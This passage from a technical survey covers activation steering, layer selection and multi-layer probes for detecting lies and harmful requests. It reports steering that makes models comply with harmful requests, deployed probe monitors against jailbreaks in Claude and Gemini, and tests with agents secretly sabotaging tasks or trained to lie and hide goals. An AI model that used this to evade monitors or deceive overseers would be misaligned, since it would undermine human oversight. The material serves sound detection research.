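Dang and Ngo combined this selection with a rotation of activations that preserves their length. They measured success by how often steering made a model comply with harmful requests. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the combination succeeded on 74% of requests, against 39% for the better of two earlier rotation methods. On Qwen2.5-7B, it tied with the better earlier method at 87.5%. They also report that results get much worse without the layer selection, but they compared the selection strategies at the rotation angle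 that worked best for their own strategy.

### Comparing layers fairly

Because activations grow with depth, Wang and colleagues scaled each push to the activation:

$$x \leftarrow x + \alpha \lVert x \rVert \hat v$$

Bajwa and Poesio instead scaled the steering vector to the gap between the class means, so that a strength of 1 moves the average negative example onto the average positive one. Billa added each difference at its original length. Bourrel and colleagues gave every vector the same length and tried several strengths.

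The choice of steering strength can change how layers rank. Suppose the gap between two classes is 5% of the activation's length at layer 8 and 20% at layer 20. A push of 12% is then 2.4 class gaps at layer 8 but 0.6 at layer 20. If steering does nothing at layer 20, the push may have been too weak. It is safest to try a range of strengths at each layer and compare the steering effects at strengths that cause equal side effects.

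Testing random directions of the same length shows how much of an effect comes simply from disturbing the model. In Wang and colleagues' four-layer test, a random direction lowered the joy score by 0.098, so the concept direction's advantage over a random one was about 0.65. At layer 27, the advantage was 0.002.

A random direction is a weak control because most random directions have little to do with anything the model represents. Bourrel and colleagues, whose own study lacked systematic controls, recommend also testing opposite directions, directions built from shuffled labels, and differences between random halves of one class. Directions for related concepts are an even stricter control. When Wang and colleagues steered with directions for five emotions and scored all five emotions each time, only the joy direction clearly raised its own emotion's score above the others in both Qwen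 and Phi-4.

Side effects also need measuring at every layer, because broken text can look like success. When Dang and Ngo added a refusal-related vector to Gemma-2-2B's activations, the model stopped using refusal phrases, and one safety classifier marked 100% of its answers as harmful while a second marked none. The model scored between 0 and 1% on five tests of general ability, so its output had become meaningless.

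To account for steering's side effects, researchers can divide the steering effect by the change in next-token probabilities on unrelated prompts. For arithmetic, Billa found a ratio of 0.84 at layer 23 and 0.09 at the middle layer. Longer vectors disturbed unrelated prompts much more, with a rank correlation of 0.96 between length and disturbance across concepts. For generated text, Wang and colleagues checked fluency, arithmetic ability and perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Steering towards joy raised perplexity from 5.6 to 8.4 but barely changed fluency or arithmetic ability.

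Selection optimism applies to steering as much as to probes, whatever the measure, so the researcher should choose the layer and the strength on one set of prompts and report the effect on another.

### Why a push can fade

Steering can change the activations at one layer without affecting the model's output. In *Stories in Space* (2026), Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B read short stories and rate how happy or sad they were. Linear probes at layer 9 predicted the ratings well, but pushing the activations along a probe's weights at a single layer did not change the ratings. Probes at later layers detected the push for only a few layers. Pushing at every layer from 7 to 14 did change the ratings, as did using a difference-in-means vector at a single layer.

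Bigelow and colleagues suggest that later layers correct the disturbance. But in their comparison, the difference-in-means vector didn't need the extra layers, which points to another factor. Probe weights are fitted to detect the concept while ignoring unrelated variation, so adding them to the activations need not produce anything like a real example of the concept. Adding a difference in means moves the activations from one class towards the other, so later blocks are more likely to process the result as they would a real example.

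Rotation can also make a push seem to fade. Suppose the residual stream carries a push forward unchanged while the concept's direction turns by 27 degrees per layer, each time towards a new dimension. The cosine between the push and the concept's direction is about 0.56 after five layers and about 0.32 after ten. A probe trained at the later layer would detect much less of the push, even though the push was still at full strength. In the story experiment, the ratings did not change either, so the push did not affect the output or the probes.

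A push also weakens relative to the residual stream as the stream grows. A push of 12 units is 12% of an activation that is 100 units long. If the activation grows to 300 units by the final layer and nothing has amplified the push, that share falls to 4%, and the final normalization reduces the push's effect on the logits accordingly.

Bourrel and colleagues found that the effect of steering faded across the layers of the speech model Wav2Vec2. Steering at layer 4 raised the share of male speakers that the next layer's probe classified as female from 8% to 99.9%. By the last layer the share was 40.6%, compared with 39.7% without steering, and the word error rate was slightly worse. Even when the effect lasts to the final layer, it may barely improve transcription. In Whisper, similar steering raised the share of male speakers classified as female at the final layer from 5.1% to 96.5%, but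 the word error rate fell by only 0.24 percentage points.

### Predicting what later layers do

For a small push, calculus gives the effect of the remaining layers. Each layer computes $h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + F_\ell(h_\ell)$, so a small change $\delta_\ell$ becomes approximately

$$\delta_{\ell+1} \approx (I + J_\ell)\,\delta_\ell$$

where $J_\ell$ is the Jacobian of $F_\ell$, the matrix of its derivatives with respect to every coordinate of its input. The identity matrix $I$ carries the push forward, and $J_\ell$ adds the layer's response. (For simplicity, this follows one token and leaves out changes that attention passes between tokens.) Over many layers the matrices multiply:

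$$\delta_L \approx (I + J_{L-1}) \cdots (I + J_{\ell+1})(I + J_\ell)\,\delta_\ell$$

If each layer after layer 10 cancels 20% of the push it receives, 11% of a push added at layer 10 remains by layer 20. If each layer lengthens the push by 10%, it is 2.6 times as long by layer 20. Equal pushes along two directions that separate the classes equally well at layer 10 can therefore differ more than twentyfold in length by layer 20.

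A linear model of depth estimates from data how a small push at one layer changes later layers. The researcher makes many such pushes, records the change at each later layer, and fits the matrix that best predicts one layer's change from the previous layer's. A researcher can instead compute the derivatives from the model itself, as Gurnee and colleagues (2026) do with the Jacobian lens. Roughly, the lens multiplies a direction by the Jacobian of all the remaining layers and then applies the unembedding, which gives the tokens that the push should favour.

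The logit lens is the special case in which every $J_\ell$ is zero, so it captures only a push's direct effect. This approximation is reasonable two layers from the end but poor in the middle of the network. That may be why using the logit lens to choose layers worked well for Billa's single-token answers, and why the lens would be a doubtful guide for tone or refusal.

A map that predicts activations well may still be a poor guide to the effects of steering. The tuned lens, a version of the logit lens with a trained correction for each layer, is better at showing when an answer first becomes available. When used to choose a layer for steering Gemma, it found the best one only for geography. For arithmetic, it chose a layer where steering had a slightly negative effect. The lens is trained to match each layer's activations to the model's final predictions on ordinary text, so it can rely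 on features that accompany an answer without causing it. The maps Gangloff fitted between layers have the same limitation, because they predict a concept's direction at a later layer, not what happens to an added vector.

Linear predictions also become unreliable for large pushes, because attention weights and feed-forward blocks respond nonlinearly. A vector 12% as long as the activation may be well outside the range where the derivative is a good approximation. The matrices differ between prompts, so averaging them can hide the fact that a push works on some texts and fails on others. Before choosing a layer this way, a researcher can test a few pushes at the intended strength on prompts left out of the fit, comparing the predicted changes with the actual ones. The predictions should at least be more accurate than assuming that the push reaches the later layer unchanged.

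## Using several layers instead of one

A researcher can read or steer several layers at once instead of choosing one. For detection, this makes sense when many layers score about equally or when the best layer changes from one dataset to the next. It makes less sense when one layer clearly does best on shifted data, or when the aim is to find where a model represents a concept. On data like the training set, several layers together barely beat the best single layer. The gains on shifted data can be larger, but few studies separate the effect of the extra layers from that of a more powerful classifier.

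### Combining layers linearly

The simplest designs all give an example a score of the form

$$s(x) = \sum_{\ell \in S} a_\ell^\top h_\ell + b$$

where $S$ is the set of layers and $a_\ell$ holds the weights on layer $\ell$. They differ in how freely those weights can vary.

| Design | Weights on layer $\ell$ | Trained weights for $K$ layers |
|---|---|---|
| Average the activations, then train one probe | $w/K$ | $d$ |
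| Learn a weight for each layer | $\alpha_\ell w$ | $d + K$ |
| Average the scores of separate probes | $w_\ell/K$, each $w_\ell$ fitted alone | $Kd$ |
| Concatenate the activations | $a_\ell$, all fitted together | $Kd$ |

(Averaging the probes' probabilities instead of their raw scores makes the third design slightly nonlinear.)

The first two designs use the same direction $w$ at every layer, so they suit a concept whose direction stays the same across layers. Score averaging also works when the direction rotates, because each layer has its own probe with its own direction, and only the probes' scores are combined.

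When a concept's direction changes between layers, averaging the probes' scores can separate the classes better than averaging the activations. Suppose the class difference has length 10 at each of two layers but points in perpendicular directions, and the noise has a standard deviation of 5 in every direction. A probe at either layer separates the classes by 2 standard deviations, for an AUROC of 0.92. Averaging the activations shortens the class difference to 7.1. If the residual stream carries the same noise through both layers, averaging doesn't reduce the noise, and the AUROC falls to 0.84. Averaging the two probes' scores instead gives an AUROC of 0.98, because the noise along one direction is independent of the noise along the other.

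Averaging the directions themselves also fails when they differ too much. The average of six perpendicular directions has a cosine of 0.41 with each of them, which would reduce an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.72. The loss is small over a few adjacent layers. If a direction turns by 27 degrees per layer, the average over five layers has a cosine of 0.95 with the middle direction and 0.88 with the outer ones.

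*SeDeM* (2026), a study of compressing long documents into stored activations, found that mixing the activations of layers 10, 12, 14 and 16 gave better answers than using any single layer. Mixing layers 4, 10, 16 and 22, which are farther apart, worked less well than mixing the closely spaced set. Learned weights and equal weights for the layers gave nearly the same F1 scores (a measure that combines precision and recall), 63.51 and 63.50. The task was question answering, so this is only indirect evidence about probes.

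*Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) uses learned layer weights to predict whether an answer came from knowledge stored in the model's parameters:

$$\bar h = \sum_\ell \alpha_\ell h_\ell, \qquad \alpha = \text{softmax}(\theta)$$

The softmax makes the weights positive and makes them sum to 1. When the classifier was a small neural network, these weights tended to spread over many layers, so the neural network version uses sparsemax, a similar function that can set weights to exactly zero. A layer's contribution also depends on the length of its activations, which grows with depth. With equal weights, a layer whose activations are three times as long contributes three times as much, so a large $\alpha_\ell$ does not show that the concept is located at layer $\ell$.

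### How much score averaging gains

If $K$ probes each have separation $d'$ and their errors have an average correlation of $\rho$, averaging their scores gives a separation of

$$d'_{\text{avg}} = d'\sqrt{\frac{K}{1 + (K-1)\rho}}$$

Five probes with independent errors would more than double the separation. If the errors had a correlation of 0.9, five probes would increase it by 4%, and the total gain would never exceed 5.4%, however many layers were added.

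Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) make the most careful comparison in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*. They trained probes to tell factual from hallucinated text, using three datasets and three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Their method, LayerMix, cross-validates a logistic regression probe at every layer, keeps the five best layers, and averages the five probes' probabilities. They averaged probabilities instead of concatenating activations so that the number of inputs to each probe would not grow with the number of layers.

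| Method | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| LayerMix, five layers | 0.954 |
| Best single layer, chosen in hindsight | 0.952 |
| Average over all layers | 0.944 |
| Middle layer | 0.941 |
| Attention across layers | 0.928 |
| Last layer | 0.918 |

A gain of 0.002 is about what the formula would predict if the five probes were equally good and their errors had a correlation of 0.97. The comparison slightly favours the single layer, because choosing the layer with the best score tends to inflate that score. LayerMix's practical benefit is that it matches the best layer without anyone having to identify it. Averaging all the layers is worse because it includes weak ones.

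Tuning the probe mattered more than adding layers. On instruction-tuned versions of the models, a stronger penalty on large weights raised the best single layer's AUROC from 0.935 to 0.957, and LayerMix reached 0.960 with the same penalty. There is also no evidence that averaging over layers would make a direction work in a new setting. In a pilot on one model, Lee, Seo and Lim took the difference-in-means direction from ready-made pairs of texts and applied it to text the model had generated. It scored 0.477, slightly below chance.

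The abstract of *Linear Probe Accuracy Scales with Model Size and Benefits from Multi-Layer Ensembling* reports much larger AUROC gains of 29% and 78% on two deception datasets where single-layer probes fail. If these gains are relative, the single-layer probe scored at most 0.56 on the second dataset, since AUROC can't exceed 1. An ensemble can help a great deal when the single-layer probe is nearly useless, but probing a different single layer might have helped too.

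### Concatenation and deployed monitors

A probe trained on the concatenated activations of $K$ layers can use the differences between layers, which separately trained probes cannot. For example, if it has weights $w$ on layer 20 and $-w$ on layer 19, its output depends only on what was added between them, because background that both layers share cancels. But it has $K$ times as many weights to fit as a single-layer probe, many of them on nearly redundant inputs.

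Combining layers has had mixed results. For prompt-injection probes tested on unfamiliar attacks and tasks, Dong and colleagues found that concatenating three adjacent layers lowered the average AUROC from 0.964 to 0.956, and the lowest score among the four positions they tried from 0.948 to 0.921.

Anthropic found the opposite when it built monitors for requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe on the concatenated activations of every layer of Claude Sonnet 4. They tested it on about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to get around the model's safeguards, with the threshold set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded against the all-layer probe, and more succeeded against probes that used fewer layers. A large training set may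 explain why the extra weights helped, but neither study varied the amount of data and the number of layers together.

The production system that guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 checks every exchange with a linear probe on the model's activations. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, a fine-tuned language model, and the system combines the two scores with weights of 0.55 and 0.45. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores were less correlated with an external classifier's scores than two external classifiers' scores were with each other. By the formula above, adding a second detector that makes different errors can help more than adding another layer that makes nearly the same ones.

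*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's probes, which use one fixed layer in the middle of the model to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers focused on how to combine information from different tokens, because probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. One of their designs uses the highest-scoring token instead of an average, so that a long harmless passage can't dilute a short harmful one. Their findings informed the probes that Google has deployed in Gemini. The two companies' results don't show which approach is better, because the models, harms and test data all differ.

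### Attention over tokens and layers

An attention-based probe lets the weights depend on the example. Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026), in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, first combine the tokens within each layer into one vector, then combine the layers' vectors into another, which a linear classifier labels. They compared three ways of combining. Direct pooling takes the mean or the maximum of each coordinate. A scoring gate computes a weight for each vector $X_i$:

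$$s_i = \tanh(w^\top X_i), \qquad \alpha = \text{softmax}(s), \qquad v = \sum_i \alpha_i X_i$$

The third is multi-head attention, which mixes information between the vectors before the probe pools them. The next table gives F1 scores on ToxicChat, a set of toxic and harmless prompts, for probes on Llama-3.2-3B. The last column is for probes trained on a different safety dataset.

| Combination | Added parameters | Trained on ToxicChat | Trained on other data |
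|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling | 3,000 | 73.5 | 53.3 |
| Scoring gate | 100,000 | 80.5 | 64.8 |
| Multi-head attention | 35 million | 84.5 | 72.9 |

The designs ranked in the same order on two larger models. But the higher-scoring designs also had more parameters, and every design read all the tokens and all the layers. The comparison therefore shows that learned combination beats fixed pooling, but it doesn't show that using many layers beats using one. A comparison with an attention probe of similar size on a single layer would test that.

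Meyoyan and Del Corro also plotted the gate's layer weights and found that no single layer dominated. The formula guarantees this. Since $\tanh$ lies between −1 and 1, no layer's weight can be more than $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times another's. With 28 layers and the embedding, the most that one layer can receive is

$$\frac{e}{e + 28e^{-1}} \approx 0.21$$

For harmless prompts, the gate gave some of its weight to the embedding layer, which is a sign that word cues may have contributed.

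Probes that use attention across layers do not always beat simpler ones. *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (2025) reports gains of up to 1.5% over simpler probes on a model's own sampled answers. The same design scored 0.928 in the LayerMix comparison, lower than an ordinary probe on the middle layer, although that test used ready-made texts rather than the model's own answers.

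### The FIBS probes

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect statements that a model believes to be false. Their dataset, FIBS, has 163,016 labelled transcripts. Every probe reads the same six layers, at relative depths of 0.3, 0.42, 0.55, 0.67, 0.8 and 0.9.

One test used SHADE-Arena, in which an AI agent does an ordinary task and sometimes also pursues a hidden, harmful one. After each of the agent's actions, the researchers appended the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's output for the answers "No" (a lie if the agent is pursuing the hidden task) and "Yes". The simplest design averages this difference over layers:

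$$\bar s(x) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{\ell \in S}\big[\sigma(s_\ell(x_{\text{No}})) - \sigma(s_\ell(x_{\text{Yes}}))\big]$$

Taking the difference removes the effect of anything in the transcript that raises the probe's score regardless of the answer. The designs differed most on Kimi K3, a large Chinese open-weight model.

| Probe | Tokens | How it combines layers | Parameters | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
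| Linear ensemble | Last | Averages scores | 43,000 | 0.89 |
| Neural-network ensemble | Last | Averages scores | 11.0 million | 0.94 |
| Covariance probe | Last two turns | Concatenates activations | 5.5 million | 0.98 |
| Axial probe | Last two turns | Attends over tokens, then layers | 8.1 million | 0.98 |

The covariance probe compresses the concatenated activations to 64 numbers per token, then classifies the transcript using the mean of each number and how the numbers vary together across tokens. On the other larger models, the four designs scored within 0.05 of one another.

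At a false-positive rate of 1%, the covariance probe on Qwen3.5-397B caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps taken after sabotage began than Kimi K3 did by reading the transcript. But all four designs use six layers, so comparing them doesn't show how much six layers add over one. The increase from 0.89 to 0.94 comes from replacing linear probes with nonlinear ones. The further increase to 0.98 could come from combining the layers jointly or from reading more tokens.

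Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested eight models fine-tuned to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. The axial probe had a median AUROC of 0.908, while a baseline that used only the probabilities the model assigned to admitting and denying the lie reached 0.913, so that result did not require a complex probe.

### Classifying the path through the layers

In *Truth as a Trajectory*, Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues (2026) use an LSTM, a neural network that processes a sequence one step at a time, to predict whether a candidate answer to a question is correct. Its input is what each layer adds to the residual stream, $d_{t,\ell} = h_{t,\ell+1} - h_{t,\ell}$ for token $t$, instead of the activations themselves. The LSTM processes these vectors through all the layers for the first token, then all the layers for the second, and so on.

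Subtracting adjacent layers removes less of the persistent information about the words than intended. The purpose is to leave what the model is computing, but the changes at one token add up to $h_L - h_0$, the final activation minus the embedding, so a network that accumulates them can recover much of what the final layer contains.

Using Llama-3.1-8B, Damirchi and colleagues trained the trajectory classifier on each of eight question-answering datasets and compared it with a linear probe on the middle layer. On test questions from the training dataset, the classifier beat the probe on five of the eight, and by about 2 percentage points on average. On questions from other datasets, it beat the probe whichever dataset it was trained on, by 0.8 to 11.7 points and 5.7 on average. When trained on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, the classifier scored 82.2% on that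 dataset, compared with 75.3% for the probe, and 79.3% on the others, compared with 70.5%.

Their ablations separate layers from tokens better than most. The table shows average accuracy on datasets absent from training.

| Classifier | Layers | Tokens | Trained on ARC-Challenge | Trained on ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Middle | Last | 70.5 | 71.0 |
| LSTM | Middle | All | 70.4 | 70.8 |
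| LSTM | All | Last | 73.7 | 76.1 |
| LSTM | All | All | 79.3 | 76.3 |

With the same LSTM and tokens, using all layers instead of only the middle one added 8.9 and 5.5 points. Using more tokens from one layer added nothing.

A poor choice of single layer does not explain the gain. Damirchi and colleagues also trained linear probes at the last 16 layers. For three training sets, choosing the best of these probes in hindsight raised average accuracy across all the test datasets by only 0.9 to 2.1 points. The trajectory classifier was still 3.9 to 9.1 points ahead. This is the best evidence so far that extra layers can help under distribution shift.

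The evidence for using changes instead of activations is weaker. Compared with the LSTM on changes, the same LSTM on raw activations transferred better when trained on ARC-Challenge (83.6% against 79.3%), about equally well when trained on ARC-Easy, and worse when trained on OpenBookQA (69.9% against 76.8%). The order of the changes did seem to matter, since a network that averaged over them transferred 3.6 to 6.1 points worse than the LSTM. But it was also a different kind of network, which may explain some of the gap.

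### Steering at several layers

Steering several layers adds a push at each of them, and the residual stream carries the earlier pushes forward. If the steering vectors have length 1 and an average cosine of $c$ with one another, the total push after $K$ layers is

$$\Big\lVert \sum_{\ell \in S} \alpha v_\ell \Big\rVert = \alpha\sqrt{K + K(K-1)c}$$

before the model's own layers respond to it. The total is $K\alpha$ for identical directions and $\sqrt{K}\alpha$ for perpendicular ones. In the emotion experiment that steered four layers at 12% each, the total was therefore roughly 24% to 48% of the activation's length.

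Nelwan and Wicaksono (2026), in *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models*, tested two strengths on two 32-layer models, $\alpha = 1$ and $\alpha = 1/\sqrt{K}$, where $K$ is the number of layers steered. If the steering vectors were perpendicular and equally long, the second strength would keep the length of their sum the same for any $K$. In the middle layers of Llama-3-8B, where steering worked best, the vectors' average cosine was 0.65. With that cosine, the sum of three vectors of equal length would be 2.63 times as long as one vector at $\alpha = 1$, and 1.52 times as long at $\alpha = 1/\sqrt{3}$. Matching the length of one vector would require an $\alpha$ of about 0.38.

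Steering several layers at once can fail at full strength but work at a lower strength, so a researcher who tries only full strength might conclude that they steered too many layers. Nelwan and Wicaksono steered models towards answers typical of a personality trait, such as a desire to create allies. When they steered one fixed set of four layers in Llama at full strength, the probability of the intended answer fell by 4 percentage points and perplexity rose by 143. At half strength ($1/\sqrt{4}$), the probability rose by 10 points and perplexity rose by only 3.

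The best layers can also differ between inputs. *Where to Steer* (2026) gives the example of positive sentiment, which may be about the acting when the text is a film review and the flavour when it is a restaurant review. The paper trains a predictor to choose a layer for each prompt and reports consistent improvements over a fixed layer.

Nelwan and Wicaksono asked how much of such a gain requires choosing layers separately for each input. For each prompt, they measured the effect of all 4,960 possible sets of three layers. A predictor given only the prompt chose sets that achieved 93% of the best possible effect on Llama and 66% on Aya.

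Nelwan and Wicaksono then tried a simpler rule. A classifier predicted whether "yes" or "no" fitted the trait, and each prediction had its own fixed set of three layers. The per-input predictor beat this rule in only 4 of 12 comparisons on Llama and none of 12 on Aya. Most of the practical benefit therefore came from knowing which answer to push towards. The outcome was always a yes or no, so the rule may not carry over to tone or open-ended text. They also did not rerun the predictor from *Where to Steer*.

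After matching the length of the total push, a researcher should also try a range of strengths and compare the designs at those that cause equal side effects, as when comparing single layers.

### When to credit the extra layers

Using several layers can bring back problems that choosing one layer can avoid. A probe that includes the first few layers can rely on word cues that would be harder to use from a later layer alone. The weights also become harder to interpret. If layers 20 and 21 carry the same signal, a probe can put all its weight on either one or split it between them and give identical scores. Averaging also cannot correct errors that occur at every layer, as might happen with a deceptive model.

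A researcher should compare the ensemble with the best single layer, chosen on validation data, and not just with the middle or last one, before concluding that the extra layers help. Both probes should use the same tokens, the same kind of classifier with a similar number of parameters, and the same amount of tuning. The researcher should tune the penalty on large weights separately for each, because concatenating $K$ identical copies of one layer makes that penalty $K$ times weaker, which can change the score even though the copies add no information.

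Another control is an ensemble of $K$ probes at the best single layer, each trained on a different random sample of the data. Averaging these probes also reduces noise, so only a gain beyond this ensemble's is due to using different layers. The researcher should compare both ensembles on the same shifted examples and resample those examples to get a confidence interval for the difference. Distinguishing a gain as small as LayerMix's 0.002 from zero requires a very large test set.

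## When the choice of layer changes a safety conclusion

A model that gives a false answer may be lying if it represents the answer as false, or simply mistaken if it doesn't. Researchers commonly check this by applying a truth probe to the activations behind the answer. In several models the result reverses with depth, so two researchers who probe different layers can reach opposite conclusions about the same answer.

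### Truth directions under honest and lying prompts

*Representations in Motion* tracks such a reversal in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers gave the model true and false statements under two kinds of system prompt, one that led to honest answers and one that told it to lie. For each kind of prompt, they computed the difference-in-means direction between true and false statements at every layer, then measured the cosine between the two directions. The directions were nearly parallel at first. Their cosine began to fall at about layer 9 of 32, and they became perpendicular in the middle layers and ended up nearly opposite.

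The paper calls this rotation, but it is divergence between the two conditions' directions, not drift in either direction from layer to layer. Both directions could drift by 27 degrees per layer and stay parallel to each other.

To check whether the result depended on wording, the researchers wrote 156 different lying prompts and compared each with the same honest prompt. They also tested three other tasks. In the sycophancy task, the system prompt told the model to agree with a user who stated a wrong opinion. In the spatial task, Alice and Bob sat facing each other, and the model had to say whether an object was on the left or the right from Bob's side instead of Alice's. The hallucination task, a negative control, gave no instruction to change the answer and compared questions that the model answered correctly at least 8 times out of 10 with questions that it got wrong at least 8 times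 out of 10.

The researchers summarized each curve by the largest drop in cosine from any layer in the first half of the model to any layer in the second half. The largest possible drop is 2. They then shuffled the true/false labels 10,000 times to see how large a drop would occur by chance.

| Task | Average largest drop | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Lying | 1.45 | below 0.0001 |
| Spatial perspective | 1.40 | below 0.0001 |
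| Sycophancy | 1.16 | 0.63 |
| Hallucination | 0.88 | 0.0003 |

In a 32-layer model, this measure picks the largest of 256 differences, so noise alone produces a sizeable drop. The shuffled comparison accounts for this, and it supports only part of the paper's conclusion. The paper groups sycophancy with lying and the spatial task, as cases where the model transforms information it has, and contrasts all three with hallucination. But shuffled labels produced a drop at least as large as the one for sycophancy 63% of the time, while the drop for hallucination was clearly larger than expected by chance.

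The sycophancy prompts also have a confound. The user's opinion was always wrong, so every true statement came with a user who called it false, and a probe could separate true from false statements using the user's words alone. The hallucination result is hard to interpret because true and false statements separated poorly when the model didn't know the answer, and they formed curves that a single direction describes badly.

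The lying result is better supported, because the researchers repeated the experiment on Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B, although OLMo followed the instruction to lie less reliably and its curves were noisier. In Llama, the drop averaged 1.45 when the model lied as instructed and 1.03 when it failed to, but the second figure comes from only six prompts. The directions also diverged in role-play with no instruction to lie, such as when the model played a salesperson who had a reason to overstate a product's quality.

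### The head-patching test

An attention block has several heads that work in parallel. The researchers looked for heads that cause the lying. They ran the model on honest prompts, replaced one head's output with its average output under lying prompts, and measured how far the logits moved towards the wrong answer. Most heads had little effect, and the few with a large effect were concentrated in layers 13 to 15.

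They then replaced up to 30 of the most influential heads together. As they replaced more heads, the answers shifted towards lies and the truth direction rotated away from its honest orientation. Replacing the same number of random heads had almost no effect. The paper concludes that these results "do not directly establish a causal effect of rotation on behavior". The same heads could cause the rotation and the lies separately. A more direct test would restore only the honest direction at a late layer and check whether the model's answers become honest.

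### Truth and the coming answer

The cosines have a simple possible explanation in which no truth direction turns at all. Suppose the difference between true and false statements has a component $t$ for whether the statement is true and a perpendicular component $a$ for the answer the model is about to give. Under an honest prompt, true statements get the answer "true", so the class difference is $t + a$. Under a lying prompt they get the answer "false", so it is $t - a$. The cosine between the two is

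$$\cos(t+a,\; t-a) = \frac{\lVert t\rVert^2 - \lVert a\rVert^2}{\lVert t\rVert^2 + \lVert a\rVert^2}$$

Before the model has prepared an answer, $a$ is zero, so the cosine is 1. The cosine falls to 0 when the two components are equally long, and to −0.8 when the answer component is three times as long as the truth component. $t$ keeps the same direction and length throughout. The spatial task fits the same pattern, with the object's position relative to Alice in place of truth.

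Cosines between the two conditions are consistent with both this account and one in which the truth direction itself rotates. Training a probe on honest and lying prompts together gives better evidence, because $a$ then has no consistent relation to truth and the probe has to use $t$.

### An illustration: one model, three layers

The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose that at every layer the true and false statements are 4 standard deviations apart in both conditions, with equal normal noise in every direction. A probe that uses the honest direction picks up only the part of the lying condition's class difference that lies along it, so on lying prompts its score is

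$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{4\cos}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\cos$ is the cosine between the honest and lying directions.

| AUROC for truth on lying prompts | Early layer | Middle layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine between the two directions | 0.9 | 0 | −0.8 |
| Probe trained on honest prompts | 0.995 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Probe trained on lying prompts | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
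| Probe trained on both | 0.997 | 0.98 | 0.81 |

The model and its answers are the same at all three layers, but a researcher testing the honest-trained probe would reach a different conclusion at each. At the early layer, they would conclude that the model knows the truth while it lies. At the middle layer, the result suggests that the model has no representation of truth under this prompt. At the late layer, the probe scores nearly every false statement above nearly every true one, as if the model believed the lie.

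The three conclusions call for different responses. A developer who thinks the model is lying would look for the incentive behind the lie. A developer who thinks the model believes the falsehood might try to correct its knowledge, which wouldn't help.

Real noise is larger in some directions than in others, so an ordinary cosine predicts transfer only roughly. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a cosine adjusted for the covariance of the activations linearly predicts how well a probe trained on one dataset works on another. In that study, probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth worked on the other four but did poorly on sycophantic lies.

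### A measured reversal

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) measured a reversal as large as the illustrative one. A system prompt gave Gemma-2-9B a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a user claiming to be an ally or a rival asked for the bit. Jayabahu trained the model with rewards for telling allies the truth and rivals the opposite. The model answered with one of two letters whose meanings changed on every trial. After training, it lied to rivals on every test trial.

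A probe trained only on conversations with allies classified the secret bit perfectly on rival conversations at earlier layers, but at the last layer its AUROC was 0.006, averaged over three training runs. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation had an AUROC of 1.000 at every measured layer from layer 4 on, including the last.

With an ally, the true bit and the answer the model should give are always the same, so the training data can't determine which of the two the probe detects. With a rival they are always opposites, so an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit is also an AUROC of 0.994 for the answer the model should give. Someone who saw only the 0.006 might report that training had taught the model to hide or forget the truth, even though the truth was still linearly readable at the same layer.

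The comparison has two weaknesses. The probe trained on both kinds of conversation had about twice as many examples, so separating the labels may not explain the whole improvement. The prompt also stated the bit outright, so the probe may have detected information copied from the prompt rather than anything the model believed.

The reversal does not always occur. In Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B models that learned to give rivals one fixed answer regardless of the bit, ally-trained probes at the last layer scored 0.815 and 0.969. The prompt used to train the probe also matters. On one prompt variant, two probes at the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B were both perfectly accurate on ally conversations, but the one trained on that variant scored 0.080 on rival conversations, while the one trained on a reference prompt scored 0.986.

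### Why separate probes miss a reversal

Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, also compared honest and deceptive prompts in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On simple affirmative statements, the deceptive prompt cut the share of correct answers from 97% to 10%. They trained a separate probe for each layer and each kind of prompt to predict the answer the model had been told to give. The probes' accuracy was high under all the prompts and peaked near layer 14 in Llama and near layer 21 in Gemma-2-9B.

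Long and colleagues infer that the model's factual signal persists under the deceptive prompt and that later layers change only the output word. Their probes can't establish this, because when a model must give the wrong answer to every statement, predicting its instructed answer is the same task as predicting the truth with the labels swapped. A new probe trained for each condition will fit the signal with either sign, as the lying-trained probe in the illustration does when it scores 0.998 at all three layers. To detect a reversal, a researcher has to apply one condition's probe to the other condition without retraining.

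Long and colleagues did find a change in the activations themselves. They used sparse autoencoder features to compare the model's average state under honest and deceptive prompts, and the two became sharply less similar between layers 10 and 16. Honest and neutral prompts remained close, with a cosine above 0.95. This range agrees well with the other measurements on the same model, where the truth directions began to diverge at layer 9 and the influential heads were in layers 13 to 15. But a difference between average states includes anything the prompts change, such as tone or the mention of dishonesty, so it isn't a measurement of truth. They also ran no causal test.

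### Negation reverses in the other direction

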